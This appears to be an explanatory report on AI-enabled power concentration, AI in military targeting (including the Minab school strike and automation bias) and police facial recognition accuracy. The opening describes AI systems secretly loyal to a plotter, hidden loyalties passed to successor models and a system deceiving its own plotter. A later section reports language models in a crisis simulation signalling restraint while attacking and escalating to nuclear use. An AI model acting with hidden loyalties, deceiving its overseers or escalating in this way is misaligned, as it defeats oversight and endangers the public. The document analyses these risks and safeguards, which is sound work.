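An AI system might also appear to serve a government while secretly working for someone else. Forethought thinks the head of an AI company would be best placed to arrange this, especially once AI did most of the company's research and few employees were left to notice. Because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and eventually reach the systems armies buy.

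In 2025 Forethought judged that doing this unnoticed would be very difficult, and it may stay difficult. Davidson points out that someone could test an old copy of the system years later with better methods and expose the plot. Armed forces also use hundreds of different systems, and their own reviewers look for sabotage by foreign spies. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, added that a system that can deceive everyone else might be deceiving the plotter too. Davidson replied that a company could have good private evidence that its system was loyal, but he agreed that this worry might make some executives hesitate.

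A president who openly demands loyalty avoids most of these difficulties, so open loyalty is the more worrying of the two in the near term.

### Exclusive access to the best systems

The third danger is that a few people have much better AI than everyone else. They could use it to plan an election campaign, find loopholes in the constitution or break into their opponents' computers. By April 2025 only three companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had ever led the results on GPQA Diamond, a hard test that Forethought used as a rough guide to which companies had the most advanced AI. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading companies, and so could a government that merged their work into one national project.

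Access to advanced AI can also be limited to a few people within a company. Safety rules might keep most employees from using a dangerous model, while the chief executive demands unrestricted use. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them. Outsiders might then not realise how much power a company had gained. Stix and colleagues propose rules on which employees may use such systems, an internal oversight board, and reports to selected government agencies before internal use begins.

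Reports to government agencies would help expose a scheming company, but not a scheming president, who may control those agencies. Forethought therefore wants legislators from all major parties to receive the information too.

Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10%, and called the number "very made up". He imagined two doubtful steps, each with about a 40% chance, which gives 16% when multiplied. He added that he should perhaps count the presidential and corporate routes separately, which would raise the total. The estimate fairly reflects how worried he is, but it is weak evidence of the actual risk.

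### Forethought's safeguards

Forethought wants rules written into law, contracts and the documents that set out how AI systems should behave. The rules would require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help anyone insert hidden loyalties into AI. They would also bar any individual from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup. An army could give each junior officer a small group of robots, so that a general would still need many people's cooperation, or it could require several officers to approve orders to a large group.

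Independent auditors with access to the training data and the inner workings of the models would check that companies followed the rules. Security measures would have to apply even to the most senior executives.

Armed forces should also buy from several developers. Davidson suggests that one company's AI could control a robot while another company's AI could shut it down. If a plotter had an independent 10% chance of corrupting each system, the chance of corrupting both would be 1%. This protects a country fairly well against a dishonest supplier, but much less against a president who can pressure both suppliers at once.

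Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove the safeguards, but replies that a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms by itself, and that other powerful people would resist losing their own influence. Some leaders are also opportunists who might seize power if it were easy but wouldn't spend years dismantling obstacles. Even ambitious people have a reason to want safeguards, because hardly anyone can be sure of ending up in charge. These replies are strongest before a crisis, when leaders still have rivals to worry about.

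Telling machines to obey the law causes a problem, because somebody has to say what the law is. If robots always obeyed the supreme court, the judges could stage a coup. Filan also pointed out that the United States exists because some of Britain's colonies broke the law. An army of perfectly obedient machines might have stopped them. Davidson agreed that even a sensible version of the rule might lock in too much, and suggested that machines could instead predict what judges would decide if they were acting in good faith.

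### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if nobody tries to take it. They agree that rulers have needed soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, and they extend this reasoning to all of society. Governments educate people partly because they need skilled workers who pay taxes. Companies make what people want partly because workers have wages to spend. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century.

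Suppose companies replace most of their workers because AI is cheaper. The process might then run like this:

1. Wages fall as a share of the economy, and the government comes to depend on taxing AI profits.
2. It has less reason to educate its citizens or keep them content, because it no longer needs their work.
3. It pays them an income so that they don't go hungry, which makes them dependent on the government.
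4. They can still vote, but they have lost their other means of putting pressure on it.

Control may become concentrated even if each decision is reasonable and every AI system does exactly what its owner asked. This is structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, whereas a coup is misuse.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that can ignore their citizens because they live on oil revenue. The comparison is useful, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive a new source of state revenue. Kulveit and colleagues would probably answer that Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its army, courts and ministries. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies another assumption, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment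 might instead cause enough unrest to halt the process, at least for a while.

The two theories lead to partly different remedies. Forethought wants several rival developers, so that none can dominate. Kulveit and colleagues see rivalry as a cause of the problem, since a company or country that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't. They suggest measuring how many important decisions AI makes and strengthening human control over institutions, but they admit that nobody has a convincing plan.

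Hadshar now holds a position between the two. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, she describes a country that still holds elections, but AI systems run by large technology companies help the parties choose their candidates. Voters pick whoever offers the best state benefits. A few very rich people decide foreign policy, and most citizens don't object because they are getting richer. She worries most about wealth, deliberate power grabs and public confusion reinforcing each other.

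### When safety measures concentrate power

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks that restricting access to powerful AI can concentrate power. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he accepts some restrictions but wants them to address specific, measurable risks.

Barak describes how a series of frightened decisions could end in disaster. In this scenario, terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics, stops the public release of new models and reserves them for national security and AI research. Rumours spread about what the secret models can do, and China begins its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

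A pause in AI development could also entrench the leading companies. Barak compares such a pause to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which favoured the countries that had already tested a bomb. He still thinks a pause that inspectors could verify should remain an option.

Barak generally prefers to release strong models widely and watch for misuse. He argues that a North Korean intelligence officer has little to lose by trying if he expects only a refusal, but may be deterred if he expects the company to discover his whole plan. This only works if the model runs on the company's own computers, so it doesn't cover open-weight models. Barak is also less sure that defenders have the advantage against biological weapons, and he supports restrictions there to buy time.

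Barak and Forethought disagree about how far an AI system should act as a check on power. Both fear AI officials who would never leak, resign or expose wrongdoing. Forethought suggests that AI should alert independent people when someone asks it for help with a coup. Barak doesn't want an "AI Snowden" that decides for itself to release classified information. He thinks a model on a secure military network knows too little about the outside world to recognise a power grab, and that commanders will insist on predictable systems. He would rather have AI monitors that work for the bodies overseeing the government and have clear instructions about what to report. Forethought's alerts could also follow rules that a legislature had approved, which would bring the two proposals closer together. Both proposals fail if the people who receive the reports are part of the plot.

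### Would capabilities spread, and would rivals remain?

Hadshar gives arguments against her own concern in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. More companies might reach the frontier of AI development, slower ones might catch up, and competition might give ordinary people better and better models. If everyone has powerful AI, they can all use it to resist concentrated control.

Her main reply is that publishing a model doesn't close the gap in computing power. A government might run a million copies of a model while a campaign group with the same model can afford only a hundred. Her second reply is that delays matter too, for the reason Hendrycks and colleagues gave, which is that a lead of a few months could become decisive if AI speeds up AI research. This reply is weaker because it depends on a speed-up whose size nobody knows yet.

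Davidson has a simpler answer, which doesn't depend on a lead. A president's opponents may have excellent AI, but they can't install it on the army's robots and they lack the legal authority to give the orders. AI could help them organise or argue in court, which might be enough early on, but probably not once the robots were on the streets.

The other objection is that rival centres of power would remain. Filan asked why the makers of fighter jets had never staged a coup. Davidson said they need soldiers to use the jets, and several manufacturers would have to conspire. He fears that autonomous weapons will remove the first obstacle and that a single dominant AI company could remove the second. But he thinks just two independent AI companies would provide much of this protection. Three companies still make the strongest public models in late 2026, so this protection exists for now.

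### Why this view distrusts both governments and companies

Hegseth's order to adopt AI quickly worries people who hold this view, even if he has no wish to misuse AI. Forethought expects the most dangerous choices about whom machines obey to be made in a rush, during a war or the threat of one. A board that can waive requirements makes such a rush easier. A contract that allows all lawful uses protects citizens only as far as the law does, and Davidson doubts that American law clearly forbids a robot army loyal to one person.

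Companies that appoint themselves guardians are also part of the problem. In 2026 Anthropic limited its model Claude Mythos, which is very good at finding security flaws, to its own staff and selected outsiders. Outsiders such as Apple and Google could use it to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. That was a sensible precaution, but it left one private company to decide who deserved protection first. Anthropic's refusal to allow some military uses is likewise one company's decision, which it can reverse.

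Forethought would make the government and the company answer to each other. Contracts could let both veto especially dangerous projects, while legislators, courts and outside auditors watched them. Davidson thinks a carefully designed national project might be safer than the loosely regulated industry of 2025, but he would prefer several regulated companies. Barak adds that Congress and the courts have been much slower than the executive branch to adapt to AI. He wants the bodies that oversee the government, as well as journalists and ordinary citizens, to have strong models of their own.

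## Does human review catch errors in military targeting?

Almost everyone who argues about military AI wants a person involved in decisions to use weapons. The Pentagon promises human judgement, and treaty campaigners want a law that requires it. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people who have to approve every machine decision will stop checking properly.

Nobody outside the armed forces can say how often reviewers catch mistakes. A strike that a lawyer or analyst cancels rarely makes the news, so nearly all the public cases are failures. These cases show how review goes wrong. The bombing of a school in the Iranian town of Minab in February 2026 is the worst of the recent American cases, and officials have described it in unusual detail.

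### From a record to a missile

The US military calls the steps from information to attack the "kill chain". Bloomberg reconstructed the version used before the Iran war in an investigation that ran as the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its sources included officials involved in the Pentagon's own inquiry, who did not want to be named. In simplified form, the steps were:

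1. Intelligence analysts record what each site is in a central database.
2. Planners feed possible targets into Maven, which combines more than 150 kinds of data.
3. Maven helps them rank the targets by how well they serve the aims of the operation.
4. Imagery specialists, lawyers and other staff check the proposed targets.
5. A commander approves them, and a crew launches the weapons.

Staff used to need hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. Before the Iran war, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. The number of targets has also grown. In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in one night. A Central Command official later said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify them. Airwars calls this the US military's first such public statement about individual strikes. Two years later, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in a day.

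Software in this process can misread an image, or it can correctly process a record that is wrong. The published accuracy figures measure only image recognition. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Those figures are old and today's models may do much better, but better image recognition wouldn't necessarily catch a wrong record, such as the database's incorrect label for the building at Minab.

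### Ten wrong targets in a thousand

Suppose an air force plans to hit 1,000 targets in a day, and 1% of them, or ten, are wrong because the records are out of date. For example, a building listed as a barracks may now be a clinic. If reviewers catch 80% of these errors, two wrong strikes go ahead. If they are rushed and catch only 50%, five do.

More reviewers should help, but how much they help depends on where they get their information.

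| Who checks the ten wrong targets | Share caught | Wrong strikes left |
|---|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 80% | 2 |
| One rushed reviewer | 50% | 5 |
| Five rushed reviewers, each with separate information | 97% | 0.3 |
| Five rushed reviewers who all rely on the same record | 50% | 5 |

The figures are invented, and real reviewers would fall somewhere between the last two rows. But the table shows how a wrong target can pass many checks. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all start from the same database entry, which wrongly calls a building a naval base, the second and third checks add very little.

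Slowing the campaign to 100 targets a day would also reduce wrong strikes from five a day to one every two days, even with the same outdated records and rushed reviewers.

### The Vincennes and the Patriots

Military crews misjudged what their machines showed them long before anyone used AI to choose targets. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed them to the crew.

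The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats when it fired, about seven minutes after the airliner took off. Officers thought the airliner was an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian identification signal. Under stress, the crew had misread the data to fit the attack they expected. The captain of a nearby American frigate had judged the same aircraft not to be a threat.

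In Iraq in 2003, the crews of Patriot air-defence batteries twice failed to catch the system's mistakes. On 23 March a Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April the system mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, and a Patriot shot it down, killing the pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the batteries had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

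The Patriot cases are examples of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The crew of the Vincennes, however, would have done better to believe their machine. So telling crews to be either more sceptical or less sceptical wouldn't have prevented both kinds of disaster. They needed a way to tell within minutes when the machine was likely to be wrong.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

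The best-known allegations of hurried review concern Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza to rate how likely people were to be militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine in April 2024, after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the person was male.

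The officers also said that the army had checked a sample of Lavender's choices before using it widely and found that about 10% were wrong. If that rate held for all 37,000 names on the list and nobody corrected the errors, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could get through the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. But an officer who checks only that a target is male won't find out that he merely shares a militant's name or uses a phone that once belonged to one.

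The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently to verify that attacking it is lawful.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an army can require an independent examination that busy officers reduce to a few seconds. Similar testimony from six officers is fairly good evidence of what happened in their units, but weaker evidence of how the whole army worked. Israel hasn't published any logs of how long each reviewer spent and how often reviewers rejected a name, which could settle much of the dispute.

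### Who trusts a machine too much

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias with an experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Some then received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also varied how reliable the adviser sounded.

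People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in their own judgement also affected whether they switched.

If soldiers behave the same way, a short course that makes officers comfortable with Maven could make their reviews worse, unless it also teaches them how the software fails. But soldiers may well behave differently. The participants were members of the public, nobody would die if they were wrong, and they weren't reviewing hundreds of targets at the end of a double shift. The experiment shows who is more likely to defer to a machine, but it didn't measure how many wrong targets a trained team would miss.

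### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Senior officials may also have to review strategic advice, which is harder to check than a label on a building. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published an experiment in which three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The action didn't have to match the signal, so a model could signal restraint and then attack.

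In 95% of Payne's 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning one intended for the battlefield rather than for destroying cities. No model surrendered or fully gave in, even when losing. Payne also built in accidents that made an action more severe than the model intended, and these occurred in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it had a limited number of turns left.

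Payne ran only 21 games, and newer models have since replaced all three that played. Different rules might have produced calmer play, and the models may have treated the exercise as a game to win. Payne didn't test human players on the same choices, so the 95% figure doesn't show that people would have done better.

In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared how 214 national security experts and an older generation of models responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. They found that the experts and the models broadly agreed but differed significantly in the particular actions they chose.

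Neither experiment required a person to approve the models' moves, so neither tested human review. Payne's results are mainly a reason to test it. A president who asked a model for advice an hour before an ultimatum expired might receive a confident, well-argued case for escalation and have little time to find the flaw in it.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab and its grounds. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, in which a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, commercial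 images also showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed changes to a building and recorded them in a digital tool, according to *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times. But the tool wasn't linked to the database that the military uses to develop targets, and the analyst's remark never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the next few years, and nobody corrected its entry.

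The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual updates, which are very slow. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence staff needed more than a year to refresh several thousand targets there. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, said the database had "long-standing deficiencies". Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

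The administration wanted an overwhelming first strike on Iran, and after negotiations collapsed, staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets, according to The New Indian Express. The school was still labeled a Revolutionary Guard site when it was entered into Maven, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day.

It then passed every remaining check. Officials told Bloomberg about several ways in which someone might have stopped it:

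- **Warnings about old data.** The Pentagon's targeting systems flagged records that needed checking again. CNN reported that senior commanders bypassed such warnings for the sake of "expediency". Analysts had refreshed mobile and more threatening targets first, which left fixed sites like the school largely unverified, according to Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*.
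- **Maven.** Some staff at US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack, expected Maven to point out stale or inconsistent information. It isn't clear why they thought it would.
- **Civilian-protection staff.** Hegseth had cut Centcom's team from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the school, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve them.
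- **Target vetting.** Commanders can order an extra check of the intelligence behind a target, in which officials look at new images and any disagreement about what the site is. Centcom did vet targets before the war, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it remains unclear whether it used this optional process.

A check by a civilian-protection team wasn't compulsory, though it had become routine after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. These teams map where civilians are near a target and suggest ways to attack it that are less dangerous to them. Even a full team might have missed the school if it had started from the same database.

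Old images may not have been the problem either. The New York Times reported that planners were using images that nobody had updated for seven years. If so, the images dated from about 2019, when the football pitch and painted walls were already there, and a person who looked closely might still have recognised a school. Officials said that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout the process, so reviewers may have had little reason to look.

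### How many people died

The most detailed count comes from the general prosecutor in Minab, who gave a final total of 156 victims in April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists them as 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. The students on the prosecutor's list were 73 boys and 47 girls, although many reports call the school a girls' school.

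Amnesty International also counted 156 dead, including 120 children, and the UN's fact-finding mission reported 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg puts the number of children killed at 123 or more. A July letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) gave a total of at least 175 dead and said that this toll would make the strike the US military's worst civilian casualty incident since 1991.

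Another common figure, 168, comes from Iranian state media. Some outlets report it as the total, and others as the number of children, plus 14 teachers. The prosecutor's itemised list is more useful than either version, but no independent body has published a final list of names that would resolve the differences.

### Was it the people or the software?

Many experts on military targeting blame the people involved. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to check its intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career while the military focused on terrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do the work. Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision to strike, though this was not a finding of the inquiry. In March, The Washington Post (2026) reported that the cause was probably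 an intelligence error on the target list.

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

This is persuasive about the wrong label. People gave the building that label, and other people failed to change it, years before the war. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg had a different complaint, that Centcom's staff relied on Maven too much. Software can work as its contract describes while its users assume it does more. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said such misunderstandings aren't uncommon.

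Maven also made it easier to attempt such a large first strike. With slower methods, planners might have had to use a shorter target list, and the school might not have been on it. The Pentagon's policy of rewarding commanders for speed had the same effect.

But automation bias only partly explains the school case. Some staff trusted software to make a check that it wasn't making. If CNN's account is right, senior officers also went ahead after the targeting system warned them that some of its information was old. A rule to "keep a human in control" would not have prevented either error, because humans were in control throughout.

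The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a group of independent experts, judged the attack more harshly, finding in September reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission concluded that American forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. It also said the school building was the intended point of impact, so the school wasn't hit by a missile meant for the base next door.

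The mission says the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, while the officials emphasise the old database entry. Both could be true, but verifying a report of one man's location would require a different kind of check from catching a label that was years out of date.

The White House spokesperson dismissed the work of the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, as "unserious nonsense", according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission's findings aren't legally binding.

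### What the unpublished inquiry leaves unknown

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the Iran school strike. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that investigators had already concluded that the United States was responsible. They submitted the full investigation in April. In October, Hegseth's advisers were telling colleagues that it would be published after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Members of Congress have proposed laws to force its release.

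So nearly everything the public knows about the review of this target comes from anonymous officials, who may be protecting themselves or their colleagues. Their accounts agree fairly well about the stale record, the missed remark and the rush. They leave these questions open:

- Did the warning about old data appear on the school's own record, and did the commander who approved the strike see it?
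- Did anyone look at a recent picture of the building, and for how long?
- What did Maven, or the Claude model inside it, add to the record before recommending the target?
- How many of the other targets on the first day rested on equally old information?

The last question matters most for judging human review in general. If the one known error among more than 1,000 targets were the only one, the error rate would be about 0.1%, but others may have gone unnoticed. Journalists and investigators look into a strike on a school full of children, but they may not look into one on a warehouse that the database wrongly lists as an arms depot, especially if few people die there.

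### Can software check the checkers?

After the attack, Palantir added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag contradictions. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also draws on Bloomberg, reports dozens of changes to Maven, stricter procedures for refreshing targets, and wider use of public information about nearby civilian activity. Maven still can't correct the main database by itself.

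Public information could help reviewers a lot because it doesn't depend on the military's own records. If a public map marks a building as a school and the military database lists it as a naval base, software can find the conflict in seconds and flag it for a person to check.

But people may check less carefully once they know that software is checking too. In the earlier example, careful reviewers caught 80% of ten wrong targets and left two. Suppose the air force adds software that independently catches half the errors. If the reviewers stay careful, an average of one wrong strike remains. If they relax and catch only 50%, the software leaves five errors and the reviewers miss half of those, so an average of 2.5 wrong strikes remain, slightly more than the two without the software. Some of Centcom's staff seem to have relied on a check like this before it existed.

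### Figures that would settle the question

The Pentagon could start by drawing a random sample of 300 targets from the first day of the attack on Iran and having people who weren't involved compare each record with what was really there. If they found no stale records, the true rate would probably be below 1%. If they found ten or twenty, the problem would extend well beyond Minab, its best-known result.

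Comparing targeting with and without AI would take more data. If one method led to wrong strikes on five of every 1,000 targets and the other on two, it would take about 6,000 targets for each method to detect the difference reliably. The Iran war alone had enough targets for that. The two groups of targets would have to be similar, though, because commanders might use AI mostly for urgent or difficult ones. The published figures should also include the targets that reviewers rejected and the civilian deaths from lawful strikes.

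Armed forces could also measure directly how well reviewers catch errors, without waiting for a war. In an exercise, organisers could plant false records, such as a hospital with an old military label, among real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports test security staff similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. About 40 planted records in each group would usually be enough to tell reviewers who catch 80% from reviewers who catch 50%. Organisers could then repeat the test with less time per target, with Maven's new warnings switched off, and with reviewers who wrongly believe that the warnings are on.

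## Does surveillance against crime stay accurate and limited?

Police who buy surveillance software usually promise that it will find the right people and that officers will use it only for the purpose that justified buying it. Each promise needs separate evidence, because a very accurate camera network would also be effective for tracking a government's critics.

### Why most alerts can be false

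A face-matching program turns each photograph into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. Engineers train it on huge collections of faces, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains. Training adjusts the program to score two photographs higher if they show the same person and lower if they show different people. The police then choose the minimum score that triggers an alert. Raising it produces fewer false matches but misses more real ones.

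Suppose cameras scan a million people, 100 of whom are wanted. The software detects 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It produces 90 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one alert in twelve is right. Most alerts are false despite the low error rate because innocent people outnumber wanted people by about 10,000 to one.

| Wanted people in the million | Innocent people flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
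|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 100 | 0.0003% | 90 | 3 | 97% |
| 1 | 0.0003% | 0.9 | 3 | 23% |

The 0.0003% in the last two rows is London's actual rate of false alerts per face scanned. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the force scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and had ten false alerts. Officers made 962 arrests after live deployments, none of them because of a false alert. The local news site South West Londoner found that false alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. So London's cameras had the problem shown in the first row of the table, and the police largely fixed it.

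The last row resembles what happened at London's railway stations. Biometric Update reports that British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces between February and July 2026 and got one alert, which was false. The trial cost more than £320,000 and led to no arrests. At the Metropolitan Police's error rate, half a million faces would produce one or two false alerts, so the railway software may have been just as accurate. The published figures don't show whether hardly anyone on the watchlist walked past or the cameras missed the people who did.

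### What laboratory tests add

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) can measure how often facial recognition software misses a match, because it knows who is in its test photographs. In one test, software searches 1.6 million police mugshots for a person, using a threshold at which 0.3% of searches for people who aren't in the database return a false match. In early 2025, the best program missed one true match in 2,000 (0.05%), a fifth of the best program's miss rate in 2020. *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) puts the leading programs' miss rates in September 2026 at about 0.05% to 0.2%.

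Mugshots are easy to match because the subject faces the camera in good light. According to Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale*, one of the leading programs missed 0.05% of matches between mugshots, but 4.74% when comparing visa photos with pictures from a kiosk, and 7.5% when searching mugshots for a face in profile. Footage from a shop's security camera is often worse than any of these photos.

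NIST also finds large differences in error rates between groups of people. Among ten leading systems, the false-positive rate for West Africans was on average about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Mislabelled photographs may exaggerate the gap, and the chief scientist of one face-recognition company said his firm saw only about a 1.5-fold difference between races in practice.

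BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people in the false alerts in London were Black. Ten cases are too few to measure a bias precisely. If half the people who passed the cameras were Black, eight or more of the ten would be Black by chance about 5% of the time. If a quarter were, this would happen about once in 2,400 times. Judging the result therefore requires knowing what share of the people who passed the cameras were Black, which the false alerts don't show.

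A false alert can also be unpleasant when it doesn't lead to an arrest. In 2024 the cameras misidentified Shaun Thompson, a community worker, and officers held him for 30 minutes even though he showed them several identity documents. He and the campaign group Big Brother Watch challenged the police in the High Court and lost in April 2026.

### Searches after a crime

The best-known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in the United States began with searches of stored photographs, not with live cameras. Britain's Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. A program that wrongly matched only one in a million pairs of different faces would return about 19 pictures of strangers when searching the whole database.

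Those strangers would be the closest lookalikes among millions of faces, so a detective or a witness could easily make the same mistake as the software. Human review is therefore a weaker check than it seems, as it was when several military reviewers all relied on one outdated record.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a blurry still from the shop's camera to his driving licence photo. Detectives then put his picture in a photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the footage but not the theft. The contractor picked him out, and police held him for about 30 hours. In a settlement in June 2024, Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a face match alone, or on a match plus a line-up that follows directly from it. The second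 rule matters more, because the detectives thought the line-up had confirmed the match.

In a more recent case, two police forces handled the same facial recognition match differently. Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. In her lawsuit, she says Fargo police relied on a match from Clearview AI, a company that searches billions of pictures from the internet, without checking it against other evidence (Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). Police in neighbouring West Fargo reportedly looked at the same match and declined to bring charges because no other evidence supported it (Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*). Fargo later admitted errors in its investigation.

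In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a man who was wrongfully arrested after a face recognition match sue the detective in his case. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

Nobody knows how common such arrests are. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group, puts the number at 16 or more. Both counts are small compared with the 2,878 arrests that New York's police made from face recognition in its first five years of use, but they include only known cases. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union says some police deliberately avoid recording that they used AI, which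 would leave defendants unable to challenge a match they don't know about.

British police make more than 300,000 retrospective facial recognition searches a year, but the police inspectorate found in November 2026 that forces generally couldn't show that the searches improved their work, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. About a third of the officers in a Home Office survey wrongly thought that a match counts as legal evidence of identity, or weren't sure. Inspectors also found investigators who acted on a match without corroborating it.

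The inspectorate also described how police handled a fault in the national search software. In 2024 the National Physical Laboratory, a government measurement institute, found that the software was more likely to return false matches for some demographic groups. Police chiefs raised the threshold for a match, which reduced both false and correct matches. Officers complained, and the chiefs lowered it again the same month. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, learned of the bias only about a year later. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing. The police had to weigh the harm of leaving crimes unsolved against the harm of suspecting innocent people, but they did so without telling the body meant to supervise them.

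The inspectors couldn't establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. The government plans to introduce a newer program, which it says shows no significant difference between groups at suitable settings.

### What the police gain

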